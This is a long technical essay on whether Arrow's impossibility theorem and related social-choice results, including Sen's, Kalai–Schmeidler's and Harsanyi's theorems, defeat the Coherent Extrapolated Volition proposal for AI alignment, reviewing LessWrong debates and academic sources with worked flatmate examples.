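A superintelligent machine would presumably notice somebody doing this to it. A more realistic worry is that it would go around the cycle on its own, rebuilding the world from B to A to C and back to B, and using up resources each time. The programmers could tell it to stop after a certain number of changes, but then the outcome would depend on where the machine started and when it had to stop.

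IIA looked like a better condition to weaken. The writer said, based on a "cursory reading", that this was a popular choice among welfare economists, and that it might be feasible for CEV. This is a large concession, because if a programmer can reasonably weaken IIA, they can choose among transitive rules that have no dictator, and the theorem limits the design of CEV but does not rule it out.

Yudkowsky asked in the comments what was supposed to go wrong if everyone had a utility function and the machine added them up, and why he should care. He later explained that he asks this first about any such theorem. The writer answered that adding utilities violates at least one of Arrow's conditions, and that because human values are fragile, an imperfect way of aggregating them would "shatter" them.

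Other users rebutted both halves of this answer. Qiaochu Yuan pointed out that Kalai and Schmeidler allow each person's utilities to have any zero and any unit, whereas Yudkowsky assumed that each person has one definite set of numbers. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover his case, and the writer apologised for the mistake. On shattered values, a user called jacobt compared CEV's problem to range voting, in which people score each option and the highest total wins. jacobt argued that worldwide range voting wouldn't be the best way to decide everything, but probably wouldn't be an existential catastrophe.

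This last point deserves more weight than it got. The harm a rule does by breaking IIA depends on which futures are close competitors. If the flatmates' rule switches between pizza and curry, they get a decent dinner either way. The "fragile values" argument requires a reason to think the rule would choose a terrible future over a good one, and weak Pareto already prevents this when everyone prefers the good one.

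Yuan thought Arrow's theorem was less relevant to CEV than one by the economist John Harsanyi, about when a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. He also warned against taking theorems too seriously, since many fail under slightly weaker assumptions. His comment has a score of 31, compared with 6 for the post.

The 2013 post drew 23 comments, bringing the total for the two posts to 41. That is a small debate by the forum's standards, and its most confident claim came from someone who admitted to knowing the economics only slightly. But the objection could still be right despite being weakly defended, so it is worth stating more carefully than it was in either post.

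### The argument, premise by premise

The version below uses Arrow's own conditions:

1. CEV needs a rule for combining the extrapolated volitions of many people, who have at least three possible futures to choose from.
2. A volition tells the rule only how a person orders those futures, and not how strongly the person prefers one to another.
3. Even if volitions did include strengths, nothing would fix how one person's strengths compare with another's.
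4. The rule must meet IIA.
5. The rule must work for every possible profile of orderings.
6. The rule must produce a complete and transitive ranking of the futures.
7. The rule must meet weak Pareto and have no dictator.
8. No rule can meet all of these requirements.

Therefore no acceptable rule exists, and nobody can carry out CEV as Yudkowsky proposed it.

Premise 8 is Arrow's theorem if premise 2 is true. Premise 3 covers the case where premise 2 is false, because a version of the theorem still holds when people's preferences have strengths that we cannot compare between people. A defender of CEV who appeals to strengths of preference therefore has to defeat both premises. They would have to show that Ana strongly prefers pizza to curry, and also that we can compare the strength of her preference with Dev's.

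The argument also depends heavily on the word "must" in premises 4 to 7. Arrow's proof shows that the requirements conflict, but it gives no reason to reject a rule that breaks one of them. The objector therefore has to argue separately that CEV must meet each requirement. A requirement that makes sense for elections may not make sense for a machine with detailed models of everybody's mind.

People have defended CEV in five main ways, each of which denies a different premise:

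| Reply | Premise it denies | What it proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences have strengths | 2 | The machine can learn how large each person's preferences are |
| Utilities on a common scale can be added | 3 | The machine can compare people's gains and choose the largest total |
| Drop IIA | 4 | The ranking of two futures may depend on what people think of others |
| Values converge under extrapolation | 5 | The rule only has to handle the similar volitions that people would really have |
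| Act only where people agree | 6 | The machine can leave some pairs of futures unranked |

Most of these had already come up in some form. The 2011 post relied on strengths of preference. Hanson and Morrow argued about a common scale in 2000, and Yudkowsky assumed one in his 2013 question. The 2013 post itself suggested weakening IIA. Hanson was challenging premise 5 when he tried to limit the theorem to expected utility maximisers, but this didn't exclude any of the rankings that cause trouble. Acting only on agreement is closest to Yudkowsky's original idea of coherence. Arbital gives the example that, after extrapolation, nearly everyone might want not to become paperclips but might still disagree about the best pizza toppings.

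Nobody in these discussions wanted to deny premise 7, but jacobt mentioned a way around the argument that isn't in the table. Arrow's theorem covers only rules that give one definite result for each profile, so it doesn't cover lotteries. A machine could pick one person at random and follow that person's volition. With the three rankings in the Condorcet cycle, A, B and C would each have a one-in-three chance of being chosen.

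Such a lottery treats everyone equally before the draw, but the winner's wishes would then settle the future for eight billion others, which is much of what people dislike about dictators. The determinism criterion in the 2011 post was perhaps meant to rule out something like this.

### Later uses

The theorem came up again on LessWrong in February 2016, but the complaint had changed. A commenter observed that nobody can aggregate preferences without adding constraints, that different constraints give different results, and that the choice between them looks arbitrary. Another user replied with a passage from Yudkowsky's 2004 essay in which he accepts that there may be several satisfactory endpoints, and doesn't mind which one people reach "as long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live".

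This answers the charge of arbitrariness fairly well, provided all the endpoints are good. It doesn't answer Arrow's theorem, which concerns having no acceptable rule at all. But the two complaints are closely connected, because once a programmer gives up one of Arrow's conditions, many rules become available and the theorem doesn't help to choose between them. Hanson made much the same point in 2000, when he called group preferences too easy to define.

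Later academic writers have also paid more attention to the choice of whose views to include. Seth Baum (2020), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, treats CEV as one of several proposals to make a machine follow the aggregate views of society, and argues that no single aggregate view exists. Designers have to decide whose views to include, how to identify those views and how to combine them, and Arrow's theorem concerns only the last of these decisions. A programmer with a perfect rule for combining views would still have to decide whether to include those of infants and chimpanzees, as Yudkowsky had noticed in 2004.

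The same issues arise for AI systems much less ambitious than CEV. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik observe that people who try to align AI with human values tend to handle disagreement by aggregating views across society, often without saying so. *Aggregation*, a chapter from a Stanford course on machine learning from human preferences, teaches Arrow's theorem to people who build such systems. It also connects Direct Preference Optimization, a common method of training language models on human comparisons, to the Borda count, the general name for the flatmates' points rule. To the extent that connection holds, developers who use the method on people with conflicting preferences are already using a rule that fails IIA.

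## Reply one: preferences have strengths

Ana might hardly mind getting curry instead of pizza, or she might mind a lot, but Arrow's rules use only her ranking, which is the same in both cases. A machine with a detailed model of Ana's mind could measure how much she minds, so it seems odd to make it combine people's wishes as if it had only their ranked ballots. Muehlhauser gave this reply in a 2011 post under the name lukeprog, citing neuroscience.

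The reply denies premise 2 of the objection but does not address premise 3, about comparing people. Whether it works depends on how much information the numbers contain, which depends on where they come from.

### Building a utility scale from gambles

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out how to derive a numerical scale from a person's choices between gambles. On Ana's scale, her favourite dish, pizza, has a utility of 1 and her least favourite, noodles, has a utility of 0. She then chooses between curry for certain and a gamble that gives her pizza with probability *p* and noodles otherwise. If *p* is close to 1 she will gamble, and if it is close to 0 she will take the curry. At some value of *p* in between, she doesn't care which she gets, and that value is her von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility for curry.

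Suppose curry's utility is 0.9. We can now predict her other choices by averaging utilities, weighted by probability. A coin toss between pizza and noodles is worth 0.5 to her, so she prefers curry. A 95% chance of pizza and a 5% chance of noodles is worth 0.95, so she prefers that to curry.

This works only if Ana's preferences between gambles are complete and transitive and meet two further axioms. *Continuity* ensures that there is a switching point. Continuity would fail if Ana found noodles so awful that she refused any gamble with even the slightest chance of getting them. *Independence* requires that if Ana prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it when a coin toss decides whether she gets the gamble she chose or some third one.

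*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) points out that real people systematically violate the independence axiom. Extrapolated people might or might not follow it more closely. But the reply is strongest if everyone has a well-behaved scale of preference strength, so we can suppose they do.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the ends of Ana's scale was arbitrary. All of these scales describe the same preferences:

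| | Pizza | Curry | Noodles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Multiplied by 90, then reduced by 80 | 10 | 1 | −80 |

In each row, curry is 90% of the way from noodles to pizza. In the last row, for example, the gap between curry and noodles is 81 and the gap between pizza and noodles is 90. Adding a constant to every number doesn't change the gaps, and multiplying every number by a positive constant doesn't change their ratios. Ana's choices between gambles can reveal only these ratios.

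These are three members of the infinite family of equivalent utility functions that Wei Dai described in the comments on the 2011 post.

Ana's 0.9 may also reflect a dislike of gambling, so it doesn't show that she likes curry nearly as much as pizza. Suppose she enjoys curry exactly half as much as pizza, doesn't enjoy noodles at all, and hates uncertainty so much that she won't give up a guaranteed curry for less than a 90% chance of pizza. Her vNM utility for curry is still 0.9.

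Mongin (1994) reports in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that most decision theorists have concluded that vNM numbers don't measure how intense a preference is. The economist John Harsanyi disagreed. He thought the real purpose of asking about gambles was to find out how much different things matter to a person. Mongin answers that logic doesn't support this step and the experimental evidence is mostly against it, so it needs a normative argument.

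A machine running CEV might instead measure the strengths of preferences from its models of people's minds. In a comment on the 2011 post, Scott Alexander worried that the neuroscience described something closer to "wanting", whereas CEV ought to use something closer to "approving". Somebody trying to give up smoking may want a cigarette intensely without approving of having one at all.

We can leave these questions open because the next argument applies to any measure of strength whose zero and unit are arbitrary.

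### Why Arrow's result survives

In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's theorem still holds for cardinal utilities that we can't compare between people. His version covers rules that take a list of utility functions, one for each person, and produce a collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the two conditions that matter most:

- *Cardinal utility without comparability*: replacing any person's scale *W* with *aW* + *b*, where *a* is positive, leaves the collective ranking unchanged. Each person can have a different *a* and *b*.
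- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives, for utilities*: if everyone's numbers for A and B are the same in two profiles, the collective ranking of A and B is the same too.

The second condition looks much less restrictive than Arrow's IIA. It lets a rule use the size of the numbers, and adding them up satisfies it. The problem comes from combining it with the first condition.

Consider the five flatmates again, with Dev and Eve's numbers fixed and three sets of numbers for the others:

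| | Ana, Ben and Cleo (each) | Dev and Eve (each) |
|---|---|---|
| Profile 1 | Pizza 10, curry 9, noodles 0 | Pizza 0, curry 10, noodles 5 |
| Profile 2 | Pizza 10, curry 1, noodles −80 | Pizza 0, curry 10, noodles 5 |
| Profile 3 | Pizza 10, curry 1, noodles 0 | Pizza 0, curry 10, noodles 5 |

Profiles 1 and 2 describe the same preferences on different scales, so the rule must give them the same collective ranking. Profiles 2 and 3 describe different preferences, but each person's numbers for pizza and curry are the same in both profiles, so the rule must rank those two dishes the same way in both. The rule therefore ranks pizza and curry the same way in profiles 1 and 3.

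But the reply was meant to make the machine take account of the difference between profiles 1 and 3. In profile 1, three people would hardly mind giving up pizza for curry, and in profile 3 they would mind a great deal. Adding up the numbers reflects this change, since curry beats pizza 47 to 30 in profile 1 and loses 23 to 30 in profile 3. A rule that meets both of Sen's conditions can't respond to it.

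The same trick works for any numbers. Suppose a person's utilities for A and B are *u*(A) and *u*(B) in one profile and *v*(A) and *v*(B) in another, and that the person prefers A in both. To turn the first pair of numbers into the second, use

*a* = (*v*(A) − *v*(B)) / (*u*(A) − *u*(B)) and *b* = *v*(A) − *a* × *u*(A).

Both gaps are positive, so *a* is positive and the change is a permitted rescaling. If the person prefers B in both profiles, both gaps are negative and *a* is still positive. If the person is indifferent in both, shifting the scale is enough. We can do this separately for each person, so whenever everyone orders A and B the same way in two profiles, the rule must rank A and B the same way in both.

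That is Arrow's original IIA. Since it holds for every pair, the collective ranking depends only on people's orderings, even though the rule receives their utilities. People can have any utilities, so every profile of orderings is still possible. If the rule also meets weak Pareto and always yields a complete and transitive ranking, Arrow's proof applies and the rule has a dictator.

The reason is intuitive. We expressed how strongly Ana prefers pizza to curry by saying that the gap between them is a tenth of the gap between pizza and noodles. With only two dishes there is only one gap, and its size depends on an arbitrary unit. Independence stops a rule from using the third dish to rank the other two, so the rule can use only their order. Cardinal utilities can still help a rule that uses the third dish or a common unit for everybody, but either approach needs a further reply to the objection.

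### Does expected utility help?

Hanson claimed in 2000 that Arrow's theorem does not apply to people who maximise expected utility. This is wrong for outcomes that involve no risk, such as a choice of dishes, because these people can rank the dishes in any order.

The claim is more interesting if the options are gambles, as they would be for a machine that can't be sure what its actions will lead to. Let M be a coin toss between A and C. For an expected utility maximiser, M's utility is always halfway between those of A and C, so M can't rank above both. Arrow's proof requires that any of its options can be at the top of someone's ranking, so its three options can't be A, M and C.

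Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, list gambles of this kind among the cases that Arrow's theorem doesn't directly cover. Their survey of such cases is discouraging for Hanson, because some version of the impossibility typically survives unless the options lie along a single line and each person likes them less the further they are from a favourite point.

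Mongin proved that the impossibility still holds for gambles. All the gambles between three outcomes A, B and C can be drawn as points in a triangle, with the certain outcomes at the corners. M is the midpoint of the side from A to C, which is why its utility depends on theirs. But for any two points in the triangle there is a third that isn't on the line through them, and a person's utilities for three such points can be any numbers. So any two gambles belong to a set of three that people can rank in any order, and Mongin uses sets like these to link one pair of gambles to another.

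He then shows that the rule would have to rank gambles by a weighted sum of people's utilities, at least when the sums aren't tied. Suppose Ana and Dev both have a weight of 1. Ana's utility for gamble X is 3 higher than for gamble Y, and Dev's is 2 lower, so X wins by 1. If we double the numbers on Dev's scale, his utility for X becomes 4 lower than for Y, so Y wins by 1. Nobody's preferences have changed, so the ranking shouldn't have changed. The same thing can happen whenever two people have positive weights, so only one person can have a positive weight, and that person is a dictator.

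Mongin's Pareto condition, which requires X to rank above Y if somebody prefers X and nobody prefers Y, is slightly stronger than Arrow's. This makes little difference, because Michel Le Breton had shown in a 1986 thesis that the impossibility holds for vNM preferences between gambles even with Arrow's condition, as Brandl and Brandt explain.

Brandl and Brandt also looked at rules that treat everyone alike, which is a stronger condition than having no dictator. They found that such a rule can meet Pareto and independence for vNM preferences only if people's preferences are dichotomous, meaning that each person divides the outcomes into good and bad and cares only about the chance of getting a good one. The rule is then approval voting, which ranks outcomes by how many people think they are good.

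This case is safe because everybody's utilities are 1 or 0. The number of people who prefer A to B, minus the number who prefer B to A, therefore equals the number who approve of A minus the number who approve of B. This means majority voting agrees with counting approvals, which can't produce a cycle. But people with these preferences have no gaps of different sizes for a machine to measure, so in the one case where vNM utilities are compatible with Arrow's conditions, they contain no more information than a list of approved options.

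### The Kalai–Schmeidler theorem

The anonymous 2013 post *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* points out that cardinal utilities aren't enough to escape Arrow's theorem. But it relies on a harder theorem instead of Sen's short argument, and gets an important part of that theorem wrong.

The economist Paul Samuelson had conjectured that Arrow's result would still hold if both the individuals and society expressed their preferences as vNM utilities. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved a version of this. In Sen's theorem the rule only has to rank the options. Here it has to produce a full set of vNM preferences for the group, including its preferences between gambles. The theorem, which Brandl and Brandt compare with Sen's and Mongin's, has these ingredients:

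- *Number of options*: there are at least four certain outcomes.
- *Inputs and output*: each person has vNM preferences, and so does the group. Changing the zero or unit of anyone's scale makes no difference.
- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers one certain outcome to another, so does the group.
- *Cardinal independence*: for any set of outcomes, the group's preferences between them, and between gambles on them, depend only on people's preferences between the same outcomes and gambles.
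- *Continuity*: a small change in people's preferences produces only a small change in the group's.

The conclusion is that the group always copies the vNM preferences of one particular person.

This is a stronger kind of dictatorship than Arrow's, and an example with only three dishes shows why the theorem needs a fourth option. Suppose the group uses Ana's utilities, with her best dish at 1 and her worst at 0, but squares the utility of the middle one. If pizza is her best dish, noodles her worst, and curry is at 0.9, the group puts curry at 0.81. Ana would choose a certain curry over a gamble with an 85% chance of pizza and a 15% chance of noodles, but the group would take the gamble. So the group always ranks the three dishes as Ana does, but it doesn't copy her preferences exactly.

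This trick fails with a fourth dish. Suppose Ana's utilities are 1, ½, ¼ and 0, so the group's are 1, ¼, 1/16 and 0. Among her top three dishes, the middle one is a third of the way from the lowest to the highest for Ana, so squaring should put it a ninth of the way up for the group. But the group's utilities put it a fifth of the way up, so the squaring rule can't hold for every set of three.

Cardinal independence also permits a rule to use more information than it may seem to. When comparing three dishes, a rule can use the fact that curry is 90% of the way from noodles to pizza. This extra information doesn't help, because the rule must also be consistent across other sets of dishes, including sets of two.

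### Continuity of what?

The 2013 post takes the continuity condition to be the vNM axiom about individuals, which Ana would break if she refused any risk of noodles. It therefore concludes that a CEV algorithm can escape the impossibility result only if it models human preferences without that axiom.

This is a misreading. Schmeidler and Kalai's continuity axiom concerns the rule for combining people's preferences. They describe it as an additional axiom, which they impose after assuming vNM utilities, and anyone with vNM utilities already meets the vNM continuity axiom. Nisan, a commenter on the 2013 post, also read their axiom as being about the combining rule.

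A rule can be discontinuous even if everybody's own preferences are continuous. Mongin gives an example called lexical individual dictatorship. With two people, the group follows Ana unless she is indifferent, in which case it follows Dev. Suppose Ana's utility for A is 0.01 higher than for B, while Dev strongly prefers B. The group ranks A first. If that 0.01 difference disappears, the group ranks B first. Giving up continuity in this way still leaves a dictator, which is not what a defender of CEV wants.

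The post's proposed escape would fail even if we accepted its premises. If the machine no longer assumes that people satisfy the vNM axiom, its rule has to handle people who violate the axiom as well as those who satisfy it, and the theorem already applies to those who satisfy it.

It isn't clear that the theorem needs the rule to be continuous. According to the abstract of Schmeidler and Kalai's paper, Samuelson's conjecture is false without continuity. But Brandl and Brandt credit Hylland (1980), in a comment also titled *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, with pointing out that the condition isn't required.

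We can settle what matters for CEV without deciding between them. Brandl and Brandt describe cardinal independence as applying to sets of two outcomes as well as larger ones. When only A and B are available, a person's vNM preferences depend only on which of the two they prefer, because anyone who prefers A will want the gamble with the better chance of A. The group's ranking of A and B can therefore depend only on how people order them. This is Arrow's IIA again, so somebody is a dictator over outcomes that are certain. The argument doesn't use continuity.

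Any discontinuous counterexample to the conjecture either has a dictator in Arrow's sense who doesn't determine all the group's preferences between gambles, or relies on a weaker independence condition. So giving up continuity, whether in people's preferences or in the rule, is not a promising way to rescue CEV.

### What the commenters found

When Yudkowsky asked about simply adding up utility functions, Nisan explained that the machine first has to choose a scale for each person. One way is normalisation, for example setting everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1, after which the machine can add up the results. Qiaochu Yuan independently worked out that a method like this fails cardinal independence.

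Suppose Ana and Dev are choosing between four dishes, and the machine normalises their utilities and adds them:

| | Pizza | Curry | Noodles | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Dev | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Pizza wins. Now suppose Ana develops a horror of sushi, and it becomes much worse for her than any of the other dishes. Her preferences between the other three stay exactly as they were, including her preferences between gambles on them. But sushi is now at the bottom of her scale, and this squeezes the others together near the top:

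| | Pizza | Curry | Noodles | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Dev | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Curry wins, although neither of them has changed their mind about pizza, curry or noodles. Ana loses her favourite dinner because of how she feels about a dish that wasn't going to win.

Nisan explained the failure slightly differently, saying that the normalisation changes if you ignore some outcomes. Strictly speaking, this is a failure of menu independence. If the machine normalises again when the restaurant runs out of sushi, Ana's scale for the other dishes goes back to 1, 0 and 0.5, and pizza beats curry by 1.5 to 1. As with the points rule, keeping the original scales prevents this, but independence still fails.

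The commenters also had a technical objection to continuity. Continuity means that a small change in people's preferences has only a small effect, so it depends on which preferences count as close together. Mathematicians specify this by choosing a topology. Yuan objected that Schmeidler and Kalai had based theirs on normalised utilities. If Ana's utilities for A and B are 0.001 and 0, normalising turns them into 1 and 0, and does the same however small the first number gets. Somebody who is completely indifferent always has 0 and 0. In this topology, therefore, no sequence of people with definite preferences can approach complete indifference.

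Yuan would have preferred something like the quotient topology, which treats two preferences as close if some of the scales representing them are close. Nisan agreed that the original choice was wrong. But the quotient topology has the odd result that complete indifference is arbitrarily close to every preference, because we can shrink anyone's scale as much as we like without changing their preferences. The dispute doesn't matter much here, since the argument from sets of two outcomes doesn't need a topology.

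Nisan thought Yudkowsky probably wouldn't care about the theorem, because he could accept a rule that used chance, was discontinuous, or broke cardinal independence. Allowing discontinuity helps little, as the dictator with a deputy shows. Breaking independence is a serious option, but then CEV avoids Arrow's theorem by breaking that condition, and the strengths of preferences only improve the resulting rule.

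Neither Sen's theorem nor the Kalai–Schmeidler theorem applies if each person has one fixed utility function, as Yudkowsky had assumed. But Yuan warned that this assumption allows for utility monsters, people whose utilities are so large that the option with the highest total is nearly always the one they prefer.

The 2011 post suggested action potentials per second, the rate at which neurons fire, as a natural unit for everyone's preferences. This goes beyond saying that preferences have strengths. If the unit worked, it would put everyone on the same scale, and premise 3 would fail along with premise 2.

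But a physical unit doesn't settle how much anybody's wishes should count. A commenter, roystgnr, imagined someone modifying their own mind to multiply their utility function by 100. They would make all the same choices, yet have a hundred times as much say in the group's decisions. Wei Dai allowed that a mind might contain one particular utility function out of the infinite family, but thought it "morally indefensible" to aggregate people's utilities on that basis. If Ana's neurons fire twice as fast as Dev's when they think about dinner, that alone doesn't justify giving her preference twice the weight.

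## Reply two: utilities on a common scale can be added

The impossibility results for cardinal utilities all assume that we are free to stretch one person's scale while leaving everyone else's alone. A defender of CEV can answer that the scales aren't independent. If one unit of Dev's utility equals one unit of Ana's, doubling his numbers overstates how much he cares, and the machine can add everyone's utilities. This reply denies premise 3 of the objection, that nothing fixes how one person's strengths of preference compare with another's.

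### Comparing units and comparing levels

We compare *units* when we set one person's gain against another's loss, as in "Dev gains more than Ana loses if the group orders curry instead of pizza." We compare *levels* when we judge who is better off, as in "Dev with pizza is worse off than Ana with curry." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines each kind of comparison by how we can change the numbers without losing information. If units are comparable, we can replace everyone's scale *W* with *aW* + *b*, where *b* can differ between people but *a* must be the same for everyone. If only levels are comparable, we can apply any increasing function to the numbers, as long as it is the same for everyone.

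Adding utilities needs only comparable units. Suppose we rescale everyone in the permitted way and compare the totals for two options, *x* and *y*. Each person's *b* appears in both totals and cancels out:

Σ(*aWᵢ*(*x*) + *bᵢ*) − Σ(*aWᵢ*(*y*) + *bᵢ*) = *a* × (Σ*Wᵢ*(*x*) − Σ*Wᵢ*(*y*))

Since *a* is positive, whichever option was ahead stays ahead. Adding also meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for utilities. It gives a total for any set of numbers, and totals always form a complete and transitive ranking. If everyone's number for *x* is higher than their number for *y*, then *x* has the higher total. Comparing *x* and *y* uses only people's numbers for those two options. Nobody is a dictator, because other people's losses can outweigh any one person's gain.

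Comparable levels allow a different rule, which ranks each option by the utility of whoever is worst off under it. The philosopher John Rawls defended a version of this rule for basic resources rather than utility. The rule also meets Arrow's conditions, and only weak Pareto takes a moment to check. If everyone is better off with *x* than with *y*, then the person who is worst off under *x* has even less utility under *y*. The lowest utility under *y* is therefore below the lowest under *x*, so the rule ranks *x* higher.

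The two rules can disagree. In the third set of numbers for the flatmates, Ana, Ben and Cleo each gave pizza 10, curry 1 and noodles 0, while Dev and Eve each gave pizza 0, curry 10 and noodles 5:

| | Total utility | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 30 | 0 |
| Curry | 23 | 1 |
| Noodles | 10 | 0 |

Adding selects pizza, and the worst-off rule selects curry. Adding requires comparing people's gains and losses, while the worst-off rule requires comparing their levels. If we take the cube root of every number, everyone's levels stay in the same order, so the worst-off rule still selects curry. But the totals become about 6.5 for pizza and 7.3 for curry, so adding now selects curry too. If we instead add 5 to all of Dev's and Eve's numbers, the gains and losses stay the same and pizza still has the higher total. But the lowest utility is now 5 for pizza and 1 for curry, so the worst-off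 rule switches to pizza.

A common zero is enough for another rule. If everybody's zero marks the same thing, such as a barely acceptable life, the machine could rank futures by how few people fall below it, with one fixed person's preference breaking ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this rule to a simple measure of poverty and finds it less attractive than the other two.

A few more conditions leave very little choice in how to define group preferences, which Hanson complained in 2000 was too easy. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert 2004) surveys the results. If only levels are comparable, a continuous rule that treats everyone alike and meets weak Pareto has to rank options by the utility of whoever is at one fixed position, such as the worst-off, the third from the bottom or the best-off. If both levels and units are comparable, and there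 are at least three people, a short list of further conditions leaves two kinds of rule. One such condition is that people whose utility is the same either way shouldn't affect the result. The first kind of rule adds utilities, perhaps with some way of breaking ties. The second is *leximin*, which compares the utility of the worst-off person first, then that of the second worst-off if there is a tie, and so on.

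### What goes wrong if the machine just adds?

Yudkowsky raised this reply in 2013 in the comments on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*. If everyone has one definite utility function in a shared unit, Arrow's theorem poses no problem.

The other complaints in that thread are about where the numbers come from. The commenter gwern pointed out that people would have an incentive to turn themselves into utility monsters, much as parties have an incentive to stuff ballot boxes if they can get away with it. Qiaochu Yuan imagined brainwashing a group of people into some arbitrary set of values and then turning them into utility monsters. hairyfigment thought the brainwashing might be unnecessary, since you could find the person whose desires are easiest to satisfy and declare that person the monster "by a trick of measurement".

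Extrapolating only people who were alive before the machine existed would prevent some of this, but anyone who expected the machine could prepare for it. Giving a monster's utility function a small weight would solve the problem, but somebody would have to decide who counts as a monster, and a person who cares a great deal for good reasons may have the same utilities as one who has tampered with their own mind.

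Yudkowsky had a similar worry. He cited theorems by Stuart Armstrong suggesting that a group can hardly reach the *Pareto frontier* without adding utilities in some sense. (An outcome is on the frontier if no alternative would make somebody better off without making anyone worse off.) He wrote that the big issue was how to choose the scaling factor. He imagined trading with a machine that wants only paperclips. He would refuse to give it a star's worth of paperclips for each small, flourishing creature it gave him, even if the trade left him better off. He suggested setting the scale by how much matter each side's wishes affect.

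AlexMennen, another LessWrong user, replied that none of this was incompatible with adding, since you could give the paperclip machine a tiny or zero scaling factor. This is correct, so Yudkowsky's discomfort was with particular weights, not with adding.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem by Harsanyi that Yuan thought more relevant than Arrow's is the subject of an earlier post by AlexMennen, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. The post tells readers who dislike adding up utilities that they had "better learn to like it". It makes three assumptions:

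- Every person is vNM-rational, meaning that their preferences between gambles fit a vNM utility scale, and so is the machine.
- If every person prefers one gamble to another, so does the machine.
- There is at least one pair of gambles on which everyone has the same strict preference.

The machine therefore maximises the expected value of a weighted sum, *c*₁*u*₁ + *c*₂*u*₂ + … + *cₙuₙ*, where *uᵢ* is a utility function for person *i* and *cᵢ* is a fixed weight.

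Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs very little mathematics. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so on each of their scales a banana is 1 and a coconut is 0. Suppose an apple is worth 0.6 to Ann and a strawberry is worth 0.4 to Bob. On the machine's own scale, a banana for each of them is 1 and a coconut for each of them is 0. We want to know how the machine values giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry. Consider two ways of tossing a coin:

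| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ann: apple; Bob: strawberry | Ann: coconut; Bob: coconut |
| Second toss | Ann: apple; Bob: coconut | Ann: coconut; Bob: strawberry |

Ann has an even chance of an apple in both rows, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry in both. Neither prefers one toss to the other, so the machine shouldn't either. The value it places on apple-and-strawberry is therefore the sum of the values it places on Ann's apple alone and Bob's strawberry alone, where "alone" means that the other person gets a coconut.

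Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana. If Bob gets a coconut regardless, only Ann's preference matters, so the machine values her apple at 0.6 times the value of her banana. If it values Ann's banana at *w* and Bob's banana at *v*, then it values an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob at 0.6*w* + 0.4*v*, a weighted sum of their utilities.

The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur with any outcome for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the theorem holds without this assumption, but the algebra is less intuitive and more than one set of weights may then fit.

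The proof also relies on a version of unanimity in which the machine is indifferent whenever everyone else is. That was Harsanyi's original condition, and on its own it permits some strange machines. One commenter on AlexMennen's post proposed this one as a counterexample to the theorem:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second person | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Third person | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
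| Machine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Among outcomes that are certain, the only strict preference all three people share is for Z over W, and the machine shares it. The machine's utilities are a weighted sum of theirs, contrary to what the commenter thought. They equal the first person's utility plus the second's minus the third's, so the machine counts the third person's satisfaction against an outcome.

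AlexMennen answered that all three people prefer a coin toss between X and Y to getting W, but the machine values the coin toss and W equally, at 0. So it breaks the unanimity assumption, which covers gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes.

In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato explains how the weights depend on the form of unanimity. If we require only that the machine be indifferent whenever everyone is, weights can be negative. If it also considers one gamble at least as good as another whenever everyone does, we can take all the weights to be zero or more. If it prefers a gamble that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, we can take every weight to be positive. The weights are unique, apart from a common factor, if for each person there is a pair of gambles between which only that person has a preference.

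### An argument against protecting the worst-off

AlexMennen used the theorem to argue that any departure from a weighted sum may lead the machine to do something that everyone thinks is worse. When a commenter asked what was wrong with maximising the lowest expected utility, he gave an example with two people:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second person | 4 | 1 | 0 |

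The machine will face either a choice between A and B or a choice between B and C, with equal probability. If it protects the worst-off, it will pick B either way, and each person's expected utility is 1. If it adds utilities, it will pick A in the first case and C in the second, and each person's expected utility is 2. Before they know which choice will come up, both people would prefer the machine that adds.

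Afterwards, though, one of them will have 4 and the other will have nothing. Someone who cares about the worst-off can say that this was certain all along, and that the two people agreed only to a gamble in which neither knew who would lose. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention several philosophers who accept unanimity for certain outcomes but reject it for uncertain ones. I don't think their position is unreasonable, but it is hard to combine with CEV, since a machine that overrides a choice everyone would have made is not obviously acting on their wishes.

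### Why this doesn't contradict Arrow

Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with Arrow's. Two of Arrow's conditions, unrestricted domain and IIA, concern what a rule does with different sets of preferences. Harsanyi considered one population whose preferences are fixed, so there is no second profile for IIA to apply to. Under his theorem, Ann's weight could be twice Bob's given their actual preferences, and half of his if either of them wanted something else.

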